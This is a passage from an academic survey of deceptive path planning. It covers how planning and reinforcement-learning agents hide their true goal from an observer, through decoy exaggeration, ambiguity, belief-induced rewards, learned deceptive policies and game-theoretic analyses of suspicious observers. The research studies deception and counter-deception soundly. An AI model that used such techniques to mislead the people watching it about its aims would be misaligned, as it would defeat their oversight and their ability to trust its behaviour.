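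One objection to the strict view is that a truthful action, in this sense, can leave the observer with a false belief. Suppose she starts out thinking the decoy goal is twice as likely as the real one. Path B's six moves up the middle column fit both goals equally well, so she still gives the decoy a probability of two thirds and may well send the assassin there. Under the strict view, none of the agent's actions is deceptive. But Price and colleagues themselves report broad agreement among philosophers that deception includes deliberately maintaining a false belief as well as creating one, and an agent that chose path B to keep her mistaken would be deceiving her by that standard.

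Their own experiment also counts ambiguity as a success for the agent. An agent following an optimal plan never makes a detour on its way to the real goal, so mirroring gives that goal the maximum score of 1, and no other goal can rank above it. If mirroring had exact costs, all its errors on optimal plans, which occurred 72% of the time on the grids, must have been ties.

The covering-state method for the nearest and real goals gives further evidence. Its average score on the grids was only 0.10, which fits two plans with a detour and eight without. Even if the combined recogniser was wrong throughout those two plans, it must have been wrong for about 69% of the other eight, compared with 31% for ordinary optimal plans. The eight plans were also optimal and, by definition, contained no deceptive actions, but they kept the real goal out of first place much more often than ordinary ones did.

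Price and colleagues' distinction helps determine whether an agent has told the observer something false. But to choose a route, an agent has to predict what the observer will believe, which requires a model of the observer, including her priors and sensors. Counting the actions that depart from an optimal plan can't replace that model.

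## Deception under uncertainty and by learned policies, 2018–2024

When the effects of actions are uncertain, an agent needs a policy instead of a fixed plan. A deceptive policy must account for what the observer believes at each moment. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, did this by making the observer's belief part of the agent's state. Later researchers considered different kinds of observers. Some calculated the policy from a complete model of the environment, and others had the agent learn it by trial and error.

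### Rewards that depend on belief

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends on the agent's state and action. Ornik and Topcu add the observer's belief B and call the result a *belief-induced reward*, L(s, B, a). In their main example, robbers are heading for one of three banks. The police see every move but don't know which bank is the target. For each time step at their bank, the robbers gain 10 if the police believe the target is a different bank and lose 10 if the police believe it is this one. The reward is zero everywhere else.

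The agent also needs to know how the belief changes. In the example, the police always believe that the robbers are heading for exactly one bank. After each move, they keep that belief with probability 1 − p, and with probability p they choose again at random among the banks that the move brought closer. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the robbers' position and their move, so a position and a belief together can serve as one state of a larger Markov decision process. For the running grid, which has 63 cells and two candidate goals, this process would have 126 states. Any standard method for solving Markov decision processes can then find the best policy, under which the agent deceives the observer whenever that increases its reward.

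Suppose this observer is equally likely to believe in either goal at the start, and p is 0.1. On the running grid, the chance that she is wrong when the agent arrives is 0.41 for path A, 0.33 for path B and 0.25 for path C. Path C is unexpectedly the least likely to leave her wrong, even though it would fool Masters and Sardina's observer for the longest. This happens because old evidence fades from her belief, and path C ends with eight moves away from the decoy goal, while path A ends with six upward moves that bring both goals closer.

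In the bank example, robbers who take the shortest route and stay at the bank eventually lose 10 at every step. With p at 0.1, the best deceptive policy earned an average of about 3.9 per step over 2,000 steps. In a typical run, the robbers reached their bank in eight steps and stayed until the police identified it as the target. They then moved towards another bank until the police believed that one was the target, and came back.

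The robbers' reward fell sharply when they were forbidden to enter either of the other two banks, but barely changed when only one was forbidden, because they could still pretend to want the remaining one.

Ornik and Topcu also tested robbers who knew less about the police:

- Robbers who knew only that p was between 0.05 and 0.2 planned for the worst case and still earned about 3.5 per step.
- Robbers who were unsure how much a successful visit would pay also earned about 3.5.
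- Robbers who could not tell what the police believed did worse than this, though still far better than honest ones.

The same method can hide an agent's position instead of its goal. In a second example, the observer knows the goal and tries to track the agent, which can accept a penalty to use camouflage that works 90% of the time. Once the observer finds the agent at the goal, the agent walks away in full view to draw the observer after it, then returns to the goal under camouflage.

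In both examples the agent repeats one trick indefinitely, and the trick keeps working because the observer has no memory of earlier rounds. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that such adversaries are easy to fool. Their average of 3.9 therefore measures how well an agent does when it has perfect knowledge of an observer that forgets.

### The maximum-entropy observer

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, gave the observer a probability for every candidate goal and derived those probabilities from the behaviour she expects. She thinks that an agent with goal G keeps its costs low but also acts somewhat randomly. Formally, she expects the policy π that reaches G with the highest possible probability and solves

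minimise the expected value of Σ γₒᵗ⁻¹ · [c(sₜ, aₜ) − α · H(π(sₜ, ·))]

H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, so the second term rewards randomness. The *efficiency parameter* α sets the size of that reward. She expects only the most efficient paths when α is close to zero, and aimless wandering when it is very large. The discount factor γₒ is slightly below 1 and keeps the sum finite.

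The solution has a simple form:

π(s, a) = exp((Q_G(s, a) − V_G(s)) / α)

Q_G(s, a) = −c(s, a) + γₒ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_G(s′)

V_G(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q_G(s, a) / α)

The first sum is over the states the action might lead to, and the second is over actions. V_G is a *soft value*, which means that every action contributes to it and better actions contribute more, whereas an ordinary optimal value depends only on the best action.

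To find the probability of a whole path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its actions. Each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel if γₒ is close to 1 and chance has little effect on behaviour. Only the first and last soft values and the cost of the journey so far remain. The cost so far is the same for every goal and cancels too, which leaves

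P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp((V_G(current state) − V_G(start)) / α)

Savas and colleagues omit the division by α from this formula, but their formula for the policy requires it. The observer's belief again depends only on the start and current states, so the agent can calculate it in advance by running a standard algorithm once for each goal.

This example on the running grid replaces the soft value with minus the shortest distance to each goal, counted in moves. At (2,6), the agent is 4 moves closer to the real goal than it was at the start and 8 moves closer to the decoy goal. With equal priors and α = 1, the decoy's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, the same as with Dragan and colleagues' formula. With α = 20, it falls to 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·²), or about 0.55.

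An observer who expects an agent to move randomly is hard to mislead because she learns little from its moves. If an agent heading for the real goal is almost as likely to go left as right, a step to the left is weak evidence of its goal. As α, the randomness she expects, grows, her belief stays closer to her priors whatever the agent does. A detour then adds moves and gains the agent nothing. In Savas and colleagues' illustration, where each move carries a penalty of 10, the agent gives up deception and takes a shortest path once α reaches 20.

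Replacing soft values with distances simplifies the arithmetic but is accurate only for small α. An agent that chooses evenly among four directions earns an entropy reward of α · log 4, or about 1.39α, per move. If α is more than about 0.72 times the penalty for a move, this reward exceeds the penalty, so the observer's imagined agent gains by wandering, and distances approximate its soft values poorly. The figures of 0.98 and 0.55 show the direction of the effect, but an exact calculation would give different numbers.

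### Exaggeration and ambiguity as costs

The agent turns these probabilities into a cost for being in each state, which is lower the better the deception. Savas and colleagues define one such cost for exaggerating towards a decoy and another for remaining ambiguous:

exaggeration: f(s) = 1 + P(real goal | s) − the highest P(G | s) among the other goals

ambiguity: f(s) = Σ Σ |P(G | s) − P(G′ | s)|, over all pairs of candidate goals

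The exaggeration cost ranges from 0, when the observer is certain that a decoy is the agent's goal, to 2, when she is certain of the real goal. The ambiguity cost is 0 when she considers all the goals equally likely.

The table adds up these costs along three paths on the running grid, again using shortest distances for the soft values. Savas and colleagues assume that an agent stays in any candidate goal it enters, which rules out Path C. Path F replaces it, going left 3, up 6 and right 7, and passes one cell from the decoy.

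| Path | Moves | Exaggeration cost, α = 1 | Exaggeration cost, α = 20 | Ambiguity cost, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18.7 | 11.5 | 17.4 |
| B | 10 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| F | 16 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 26.3 |

Path F is the best of the three for exaggeration when the observer expects efficiency, despite its length. If the observer expects randomness, every cell adds a penalty of about 1, so the shortest path, B, is best. Path B is also the best for ambiguity.

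The agent can adjust how far out of its way it will go by multiplying each state's cost by γₐ raised to the power of Tmin(s), the smallest number of steps in which it could have reached that state. With γₐ = 1, the cost is unchanged. With γₐ = 0.8, the cost of a state ten steps from the start falls to about a tenth of its original value, so a long detour adds little to the total. In Savas and colleagues' illustration, with α = 6, lowering γₐ from 1 to 0.8 changed the agent's path from a modest exaggeration to a trip by way of the decoy.

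### Two linear programs

The agent's problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those that reach the real goal with the highest possible probability. Savas and colleagues solve it with a linear program whose variables x(s, a) are the expected numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s. Writing g for the cost after the adjustment by γₐ, the program is

minimise Σ g(s, a) · x(s, a)

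subject to two conditions. The first is a balance for each state:

Σ x(s, a) − Σ P(s′, a, s) · x(s′, a) = 1 at the start, and 0 in every other state

The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start, which it leaves once more than it enters. This prevents the program from using a cheap state that the agent has no way of reaching. The second condition makes the agent arrive:

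Σ P(s, a, real goal) · x(s, a) = the highest possible probability of reaching the real goal

Without it, the agent might end its journey at the decoy or circle for ever in states that cost nothing.

A solution can still contain pointless visits to states with zero cost. A second linear program removes them. It keeps both conditions, adds a third that holds the total deception cost at the minimum already found, and minimises the total number of actions. The policy then takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits:

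π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′)

In states the agent never visits, it chooses at random.

A linear program finds the best solution over the whole map, so it cannot get stuck on the wrong side of a building as Dragan and colleagues' gradient descent can. It also avoids a fault in the 2020 integer program, in which loops disconnected from the agent's route could raise the score. In the linear program, a loop can only worsen the objective or leave it unchanged, and the second program removes the loops that leave it unchanged.

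### Two maps, 560 people

Savas and colleagues tested the exaggerated paths in two online studies. Each participant saw part of one path, guessed the agent's goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The paths stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their length, and 20 people saw each combination of method and stopping point.

The first study had 320 participants and used a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals far apart. It compared four paths: the linear program's path, Masters and Sardina's route via the decoy, a path from Dragan and colleagues' gradient descent, and a shortest path. The first two misled significantly more people than the other two. The linear program's path produced about ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the gradient descent path. The linear program's path and the decoy route kept people guessing wrong up to the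 halfway point, while the gradient descent path revealed the goal soon after the first quarter.

The study gives no reason to prefer the linear program to the simple trip via the decoy, and Savas and colleagues had not predicted a difference. The statistics printed for the main test also seem to contain a mistake, since their degrees of freedom match an experiment with three methods and 240 participants, which is the design of the second study.

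That study used a map with four goals. The closest decoy lay on the way to the real goal, so the route via the decoy was also the shortest path, and the study did not test the shortest path as a separate condition. Because this route took no detour, it misled few people. The linear program was significantly more deceptive than this route on every measure, but it did not differ significantly from gradient descent in wrong guesses or confidence. It did better than gradient descent only when participants could also name a second most likely goal, because gradient descent often left the real goal as their second choice, while the linear program's path tended to keep it out of both guesses.

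The comparison put Masters and Sardina's planner at a disadvantage. The planner looks for the decoy with the smallest radius, and a decoy on the way to the real goal has the largest radius possible at its distance, so the planner might have chosen a different one. Each study also used only one map, with one path per method. The studies are good evidence of how people read those paths, but weaker evidence about the methods in general.

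### Deception with a deadline

Savas and colleagues' last example is set on the streets of Manhattan, with travel times based on speed data from Uber. The time to drive each street is random, so a state consists of a junction and the time elapsed, in half-minute steps. The agent must reach its goal before a deadline with a probability of at least 0.8, and this requirement replaces the condition on arrival in the linear program.

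With a deadline of 30 minutes, the agent takes a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it heads for the decoy first. A convoy's planner could use this method to decide how much deception still allows the convoy to arrive on time in four journeys out of five. The integer program of 2020 could limit distance but not the risk of being late.

The example involved no observers, so it shows only that the program respects the deadline. Savas and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows the observer's cost function and her α, and left for later how badly a policy performs if these are wrong.

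### The ambiguity model

The linear program requires the probability of every outcome of every action. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions, can work without these probabilities. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang, Miller and Masters used it to hide an agent's reward function, which serves as its goal. The observer knows a set of candidate reward functions but not which one is the agent's.

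Their *ambiguity model* starts with a separate Q-function for each candidate. Like the Q-values in inverse planning, it scores each action in each state, but by expected future reward instead of cost. For a sequence of observed actions, the agent adds up how far each one fell short of the best available:

Δᵢ = Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′))

Δᵢ is zero if the behaviour has been perfect for candidate i and negative otherwise. The observer's probability for the candidate is proportional to its prior times exp(Δᵢ). At each step, the agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real reward. It predicts the observer's belief after each one and takes the one that would make that belief's entropy highest. The printed formula minimises this entropy, but the explanation makes clear that the agent maximises it.

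On the running grid, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, the first move has the same effect as under inverse planning. Going right would raise the real goal's probability to 0.88, while going up would leave it at 0.5, so the agent goes up. It keeps going up until it reaches the top row, where only a move to the right brings the real goal closer. The model therefore produces path B without searching for a path.

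With more goals, the agent can waste time trying to stay ambiguous between all of them. On one of Liu and colleagues' maps, it zigzagged repeatedly. They therefore let it ignore any false goal that its next action would no longer serve. Vered and Kaminka's recogniser removes goals in a similar way, but unlike the agent, it cannot bring them back later. With this pruning, the agent dropped three false goals one after another and took a much straighter path.

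Liu and colleagues also tried an *irrationality model*, which picks actions by a weighted sum of their value for the real reward and how pointless the agent's behaviour looks for every candidate reward. Giving the second term more weight makes the agent meander more.

They tested both models on 40 path-planning problems with maps of up to 100 by 100 cells, and on ten maps from the game Pacman. They measured deception with Masters and Sardina's simulation score, which is the strongest decoy's lead over the real goal, averaged along the path.

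| Agent | Average simulation score | Difference from honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | – |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 | p = 0.04 |
| Irrationality model, weight 0.3 | −0.13 | p = 0.009 |
| Irrationality model, higher weight | −0.009 | p < 0.001 |

All the averages are below zero, so even the most deceptive agent only brought the recogniser to a tie on average. That agent sometimes took paths more than four times as long as the shortest. The paper gives the agent's weight as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. The ambiguity model had a smaller effect but took shorter paths than either version of the irrationality model.

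In a study with 69 people, each participant judged 38 partial paths after a warning that the agent might be hiding its destination. Even when the agent was honest, participants identified its destination less accurately than the recogniser did, and after seeing a quarter of the path they were close to chance. Early on, honest paths misled them, perhaps because they expected a trick and looked elsewhere for the destination. With three goals and 75% of the path visible, they identified the ambiguity model's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, but the difference was under three percentage points and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise.

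### Learning without a map

Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-functions for the path-planning problems from a complete map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model fails if the agent has to learn the Q-functions by exploring.

An agent learns accurate values only for places it visits often. The ambiguity model trains a separate honest learner for each candidate goal, and each learner spends most of its time on the direct routes to its own goal. The deceptive agent travels through the space between those routes, where none of the learners has much experience. As a result, it chooses actions that neither confuse the observer nor bring it closer to its goal, and sometimes it never arrives.

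Lewis and Miller's solution, the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* or DEAM, is to train the learners together while the agent behaves deceptively. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Each learner proposes an action for its own candidate reward.
2. The agent discards proposals that don't bring the real reward close enough.
3. It calculates the entropy of the observer's belief after each remaining action and picks one at random, favouring those with high entropy.
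4. Every learner records the result, including the reward its own candidate would have given.

The randomness in the third step declines during training. Without this randomness, early errors compound. A learner that starts with large values distorts the observer's predicted belief in favour of its own proposals. The agent then follows those proposals too often, and the resulting rewards increase the values further.

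Each learner proposes just one action, so the agent doesn't have to compare every possible action. DEAM can therefore handle continuous choices, such as speed and direction, but the best action may not be among those proposed.

On 40 grid problems, DEAM's path costs were about 1.1 times the optimum, compared with about 1.6 times for the ambiguity model when it learned by exploring. In the training experiments, the ambiguity model's path costs were still around four times the optimum at the end. DEAM settled on a consistent path after about 70% of its 2.4 to 3 million training steps, while the ambiguity model never did. Both hid the real goal significantly better than an honest agent, but neither did so significantly better than a version of the ambiguity model with exact values. The score of the ambiguity model that learned by exploring overstates its skill at deception, because an agent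 that gets lost reveals little about its destination, and its failures to arrive lowered the real goal's average probability.

### A pirate in pursuit

Lewis and Miller then added a pirate, who infers the agent's goal from its movements, heads for the likeliest candidate and tries to capture the agent when it arrives. Agent and pirate move at the same speed from random starting points, so every detour gives the pirate time to catch up. On the grids, the pirate captured

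- DEAM in 54.0% of trials
- the ambiguity model with exact values in 57.1%
- the honest agent in 64.5%
- the ambiguity model with learned values in 79.5%

DEAM's lead over the version with exact values is small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over the honest agent is larger, but still modest and smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected. They found two ways in which deception backfired. Sometimes it lowered the pirate's confidence in the real goal without changing which goal he thought most likely, so he kept sailing in the right direction while the agent wasted moves. At other times he believed a decoy was the real goal, but the decoy lay on his way to the real one, so heading for it brought him closer.

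Both failures come from rewarding the agent for uncertainty in the observer's belief rather than for the observer's actions. Ornik and Topcu's robbers don't have this problem, because their reward depends on whether the police would catch them. To avoid it, DEAM would need the pirate's location and a prediction of how each change in his belief would alter his course.

With looser pruning, the agent became more ambiguous but wandered between the candidate goals without reaching any. Lewis and Miller had to use the strictest setting for it to reach its goal reliably, which leaves little room to adjust the balance between secrecy and speed. Their observer is also naive and starts each journey afresh. Cao and colleagues later found that both the ambiguity model and DEAM lost their effect against an observer that learned over 400 journeys.

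### One policy for many maps

All these agents have to start again if the map or the goals change. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a policy that works on maps not used in training. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, using the same calculation at every node, so the size and shape of the map can vary.

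The agent sees only the part of the map within k steps of its position. For each node there, it knows whether it has already visited the node, how far the node is from each candidate goal, and how much time is left. Fatemi and colleagues describe this as local perception, but on a map with walls, the distances to the goals reveal a good deal about places the agent can't see, so those distances have to come from a source other than the agent.

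During training, the agent earns a bonus for deception the first time it enters a node, so it gains nothing by circling. It receives 1 for reaching the real goal. If it misses the deadline, it receives −1 and forfeits all its bonuses. The bonus for exaggeration is the simulation score, calculated for Savas and colleagues' observer.

Their ambiguity cost did not carry over in the same way. As a reward for a learner, it mainly penalised being close to any goal and gave hardly any guidance further away. Fatemi and colleagues think this did not trouble the linear program because it works with the whole path at once, whereas a learner has to find good paths by sampling them. They replaced the cost with a bonus based on distance. For each decoy G, it is

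1 − |d(s, G) − d(s, real goal)| / d(G, real goal)

On the example grid, this value is 1 in column 4, 0.5 at (2,6) and 0 in the outermost columns. It falls by the same amount with each column away from column 4, so the agent can always tell which way to move to become more ambiguous.

Training used six maps, three of 8 by 8 cells and three of 16 by 16, with one decoy. The program varied the start, the goals and the deadline over 98,304 practice journeys. The shortest deadline allowed only an efficient path, and the longest allowed a trip via the decoy. The best exaggerating policy had four layers and a view of four steps in every direction. The best ambiguous policy had two layers, and policies with a single layer failed to deceive.

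On larger, unfamiliar grids, with a deadline 1.5 times the shortest distance, the exaggerating policy passed the decoy before turning to the real goal, and the ambiguous one stayed between the two. Changing the deadline changed the amount of deception without retraining. With no time to spare, the agent took a shortest path, and with 30, 60 or 90 extra steps it strayed progressively further. The agent can respond to a new deadline mid-journey, whereas a planner would have to solve the problem again.

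The policies also worked in a simulated forest without further training. Fatemi and colleagues turned the forest into a graph by drawing lines that keep as far as possible from the nearest trees, and the agent moved along those lines.

The examples on unfamiliar grids are less conclusive than they look, because Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals by hand to show the policies at their best. The distance bonus also does not model the observer and, like Masters and Sardina's biased strategy, fails if the start is nearer to one goal than the other. Suppose a convoy starts 10 kilometres from its real destination and 4 from the decoy, and drives to a junction 6 kilometres from each. The bonus is at its maximum there, but the convoy has come 4 kilometres closer to its destination and moved 2 kilometres further from the decoy, so any of the observers who compare costs would identify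 the real destination.

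## Observers who expect to be deceived, 2000–2026

Most observers in this literature, from Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser to the pirate that chased Lewis and Miller's agent, assume that the agent is not hiding its goal. Even *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) starts from an observer who expects the agent to take a roughly optimal path. An observer who knows that the agent may be deceptive can instead ignore what she sees and act on her priors, so if she plays well, no deception can leave her worse off than if she had seen nothing. It remains open how close to that limit a deceiver can push her, and what the deceiver must give up to do so. Game theorists had partial answers well before the term "deceptive path-planning" existed.

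### When observations are worth nothing

In *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000) analysed an air strike in which the hidden fact is where the defender's units are, not a goal. The defender divides three units between two targets, and the attacker, who is the observer, then strikes one target. The attacker's cost is 0 if that target has no units, c₁ if it has one, c₂ if two and 1 if all three, where 0 < c₁ ≤ c₂ < 1. The defender tries to maximise this cost.

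With no information, the attacker can only choose between the two targets at random, with equal probability. The defender also chooses at random which target to favour. It puts all three units there if c₁ + c₂ is at most 1, and otherwise puts two there and one at the other target. The attacker's average loss is then the higher of 1/2 and (c₁ + c₂)/2.

In the second version of the game, the defender can leave one unit uncamouflaged, and the attacker sees a unit only if it is uncamouflaged. Hespanha and colleagues call the attacker's strategy *blind* if she ignores the sighting, *naive* if she avoids the target where she saw a unit, and *counter-deceptive* if she strikes it. The defender might show the unit at the weaker target, hoping that a naive attacker will strike the stronger one. But because the defender controls everything the attacker sees, she gains nothing by using the sighting.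 She can play blind, so the value of the game is the same as before.

The third version gives the attacker a sensor that sometimes detects hidden units too, so it also picks up information that the defender would rather keep from her. Let q be the chance of detecting a given hidden unit and p the chance of detecting a shown one. In a later book chapter, Hespanha, in *Application and Value of Deception*, calls the sensor *trustworthy* if two hidden units are at least as likely to set it off as one shown unit:

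1 − (1 − q)² ≥ p

The table applies his formulas to a sensor with q = 0.3, which is trustworthy as long as p is at most 0.51. The last column is the share of the time the defender hides two units at one target and shows the lone unit at the other.

| Sensor | c₁ and c₂ | Cost without sensor | Cost with sensor | Attacker's strategy | Defender deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (p = 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.63 | naive | 100% |
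| Untrustworthy (p = 0.8) | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | blind | 42% |
| Untrustworthy (p = 0.8) | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | blind 60%, naive 40% | 88% |

In the first row, the attacker does best by trusting her sensor, even though she knows that the defender always deceives, because the two hidden units reveal their presence more often than the lone unit draws attention.

In the second row, deception makes the sensor useless. The defender shows the lone unit 42% of the time and hides everything otherwise, so the sensor goes off at the weaker target with probability 0.58 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.51, the same as at the stronger one. The attacker therefore learns nothing from a detection. If the defender never showed a unit, the attacker could use the sensor to cut her cost to 0.62. Deception raises her cost by 0.03, back to what it would be without the sensor, but cannot raise it further.

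In the third row, two units protect a target poorly, so the defender would rather keep all three together, but deception requires splitting them. Hespanha attributes the attacker's gain to the defender limiting its deception, which leaves some information in the observations. His formulas suggest another reason. The defender deceives 88% of the time, and at that rate the attacker does equally well whether she follows the sensor or ignores it. The sensor benefits her, even without providing useful information, because the defender gives up its best formation to keep her uninformed.

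### A guarding game on the grid

The same effect appears on the grid from the running example when the observer has to act on her belief. The real goal is equally likely to be the top-right or top-left corner, and only the agent knows which. The observer watches six moves and then commits a guard to one corner. The agent loses 1 point for every move beyond the shortest path, and 20 points if its goal is guarded.

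Assume first that only paths A and C and their mirror images exist. After six moves the agent is at (8,2) or (0,2), and either goal could explain either position. On path A it has approached its real goal, and on path C the other one. If the observer guards the side it approached with probability p, the agent's expected costs are

path A: 20p
path C: 8 + 20(1 − p)

| Observer guards the side approached | Cost of path A | Cost of path C | Agent's better path |
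|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | 8 | C |
| With probability 0.7 | 14 | 14 | either |
| With probability 0.5 | 10 | 18 | A |
| Never | 0 | 28 | A |

The first row shows the naive observer. The last row shows an observer who assumes that every move is a lie. She does even worse, because the agent can deceive her just by being honest. The agent has nothing to exploit when the two costs are equal, at p = 0.7.

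The agent has to lie exactly half the time, as the robot in Dragan and colleagues' repeated game did, although lying carried no penalty for the robot. At any other rate, the observer could exploit the pattern. At one half, she learns nothing from the agent's position and guards the correct corner half the time whatever she does. Her 0.7 is therefore the rate that leaves the agent with no reason to lie more or less, rather than an expression of what she believes.

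For a general guarding cost L, equal costs require

L · p = 8 + L(1 − p)

p = 1/2 + 4/L

and the agent's expected cost is L/2 + 4. This holds for L above 8. Below that, the detour costs more than being caught, so the agent never lies and the observer always guards the side approached. Above it, the agent's rate of lying stays at one half whatever the value of L. A longer detour would make the observer more trusting but the agent no more honest.

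The agent's loss of 14 is made up of 10 from being guarded half the time and 4 from taking an eight-move detour half the time. The observer learns nothing, but her presence adds 4 to the agent's loss.

If path B is also open, the agent can go straight up for six moves whichever corner it wants. The observer again has to guess, and the agent's loss is only 10. No path can do better, because the observer can always keep the loss from falling below 10 by tossing a coin. Path B and its mirror image begin with the same moves, as a secure obfuscating planner would require.

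The better kind of deception depends on the observer. Against a naive observer, path C costs 8 and path B costs 10, so showing the false is better than hiding the real. Against an observer who expects deception, path B still costs 10, but relying on paths A and C costs 14.

### Guarding at every step

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, studied an observer who decides repeatedly, unlike the guard on the grid, who decides once. An attacker travels across a map to one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. For each unit of travel time, a defender receives one unit of defence, assigns it to one of the goals after seeing the latest move, and cannot take it back. The attacker wants as little defence as possible at its real goal when it arrives.

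The solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by switching and the defender's beliefs follow from the attacker's actual strategy. The belief update is

P(goal | moves so far) ∝ previous probability · P(latest move | moves before it, goal)

This is goal recognition by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, except that the last factor comes from the strategy of an agent that wants to mislead rather than from an assumption that the agent acts efficiently.

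Rostobaya and colleagues found a simple strategy for the defender. She picks the goal with the higher prior, g₁, and remembers only the shortest distance from it that the attacker has reached so far. At each move she defends g₁ with probability

new progress towards g₁ / length of the move

and otherwise defends the other goal. Whatever the attacker does, an attacker bound for g₁ then faces an expected defence at least equal to its initial distance from g₁.

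On the running grid, this means the observer assigns a unit to the right-hand goal whenever the agent gets closer to it than ever before, and to the left-hand goal otherwise. If the agent visits the wrong goal and moves on, its real goal is obvious, and she defends that goal for the rest of the journey. The table shows the defence the agent meets.

| Path, or its mirror image | Real goal on the right | Real goal on the left |
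|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

No path holds her below 10 when the goal is on the right or below 4 when it is on the left, so with equal priors she can secure an average of 7. The agent can hold her to 7 by taking path B or its mirror image. She must then place six units without any information, and on average half are wasted, while the last four go to the real goal. Since neither side can do better, the value of the game is 7.

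If the observer had known the goal from the start, she would have placed all ten units correctly. Deception therefore saves the agent 3 units, and exaggeration saves no more than ambiguity does. If she gives the right-hand goal a prior of b, where b is at least one half, the same argument gives a value of 4 + 6b. At b = 0.9 deception saves only 0.6 units, because an observer with a strong and accurate prior has little need to watch.

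On maps where no shortest path serves both goals for long, the equilibrium agent chooses randomly between shortest and longer paths. Rostobaya and colleagues report that in numerical experiments their strategies had advantages over earlier methods that optimise against a fixed observer. They also found that how much deception is worthwhile depends on the map and the agent's position. Their solution covers only two candidate goals and assumes the observer sees every move and both sides know the priors.

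In an earlier motion-deception game by Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2023), played on a grid without obstacles, a "Mover" knows the true goal and an "Eater" does not. The Eater prepares for the worst case instead of the average one. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) also measures deception by the outcome of the game rather than by the observer's belief, which avoids the problem that Lewis and Miller's agent had with the pirate.

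Such games are usually hard to solve. McEneaney and Singh (2007) write in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle* that the value of a discrete stochastic game is defined over every possible probability distribution on its states, and that even simple games become difficult to analyse when observations are imperfect. In *Deception in two-player zero-sum stochastic games*, Singh limited the problem to games in which only one player lacks information. Rostobaya and colleagues' result is unusual because their defender needs to remember only one number.

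Deception also has limits in games that are not played on a map. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) treats the deceiver's private information as a point on a line. In equilibrium, deception can work only if that point lies in one region of the line.

In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) model a predator approaching its prey through a noisy forest. In a safe forest, each noise is independent of the last. An approaching predator adds noise of its own, and the prey updates its belief about the danger and decides whether to stay vigilant. They show that, in equilibrium, deception makes a streak more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. An observer who listened for such streaks would be looking for a very different sign of deception from inefficiency.

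### When the players see different games

All of these equilibria assume that both players know the map and each other's options. A *hypergame* instead lets each player have a different model of the game. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) defines a pair of games on the same graph. Player 2 tries to reach a set of target states F, and player 1 has placed traps at the states X and fake targets at the states Y. In the true game, player 2 can never leave a state in X or Y after entering it. In player 2's *perceptual game*, the traps are ordinary states and the targets are F and Y together. Player 2 can therefore choose to enter a fake target even if it reasons perfectly.

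The work's own running example has 12 states. The guarding game also shows how much an agent can gain when the observer has a false model. Suppose path B is closed again, and the observer wrongly believes that a wall blocks the top row. She thinks path C does not exist, so an agent at (0,2) must be heading for the top-left corner. She guards that corner every time, and the agent takes path C at a cost of 8. This is 6 less than its cost when she knows the map, and 2 less than the cost of path B if it were open.

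She behaves exactly like the naive observer, though her reasoning is sound. A naive observer is in effect playing a game that leaves out the deceptive moves. She may make this mistake only on the first journey, since she will see the agent cross the top row and can then correct her map.

### Recognisers that grow suspicious

A recogniser can also allow for deception without solving a game. Masters and Sardina designed their 2019 recogniser to lose confidence when the agent seems irrational, after finding that the 2010 formula does the opposite. In their example, an agent sets off efficiently towards one of three goals, then repeatedly loops back to the same point. With β = 0.1, the 2010 formula gives the goal it first headed for a probability of 0.42 on the first visit to that point and 0.48 on the tenth. The probability rises even though the extra moves count equally against every goal and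 should make an observer less sure. Masters and Sardina traced the effect to the logistic function and removed it by using a plain exponential instead.

Their replacement has a *rationality measure*, the best ratio over all the goals between the optimal cost and the cost by way of the observations:

rationality = max over g of optc(s, g) / optc(s, O, g)

P(g | O) ∝ exp(−β · cost difference), with β = rationalityᵞ

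The constant γ sets how fast confidence falls. With γ = 2, the probability of the looping agent's apparent goal drops from 98% to 58% on the second visit and to 34% by the tenth, close to an even split among the three goals. On a zigzagging path, the 2010 formula with β = 1 gave one goal a probability of 98% and, a little later, another more than 99%. The new formula gave the same goals 63% and 60%.

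The next table shows the formula's results for path C on the running grid, again with γ = 2, alongside those of an exponential whose β stays at 1.

| Position | Moves made | Rationality | P(real goal), β = 1 | P(real goal), self-adjusting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,6), the decoy | 10 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| (2,6) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
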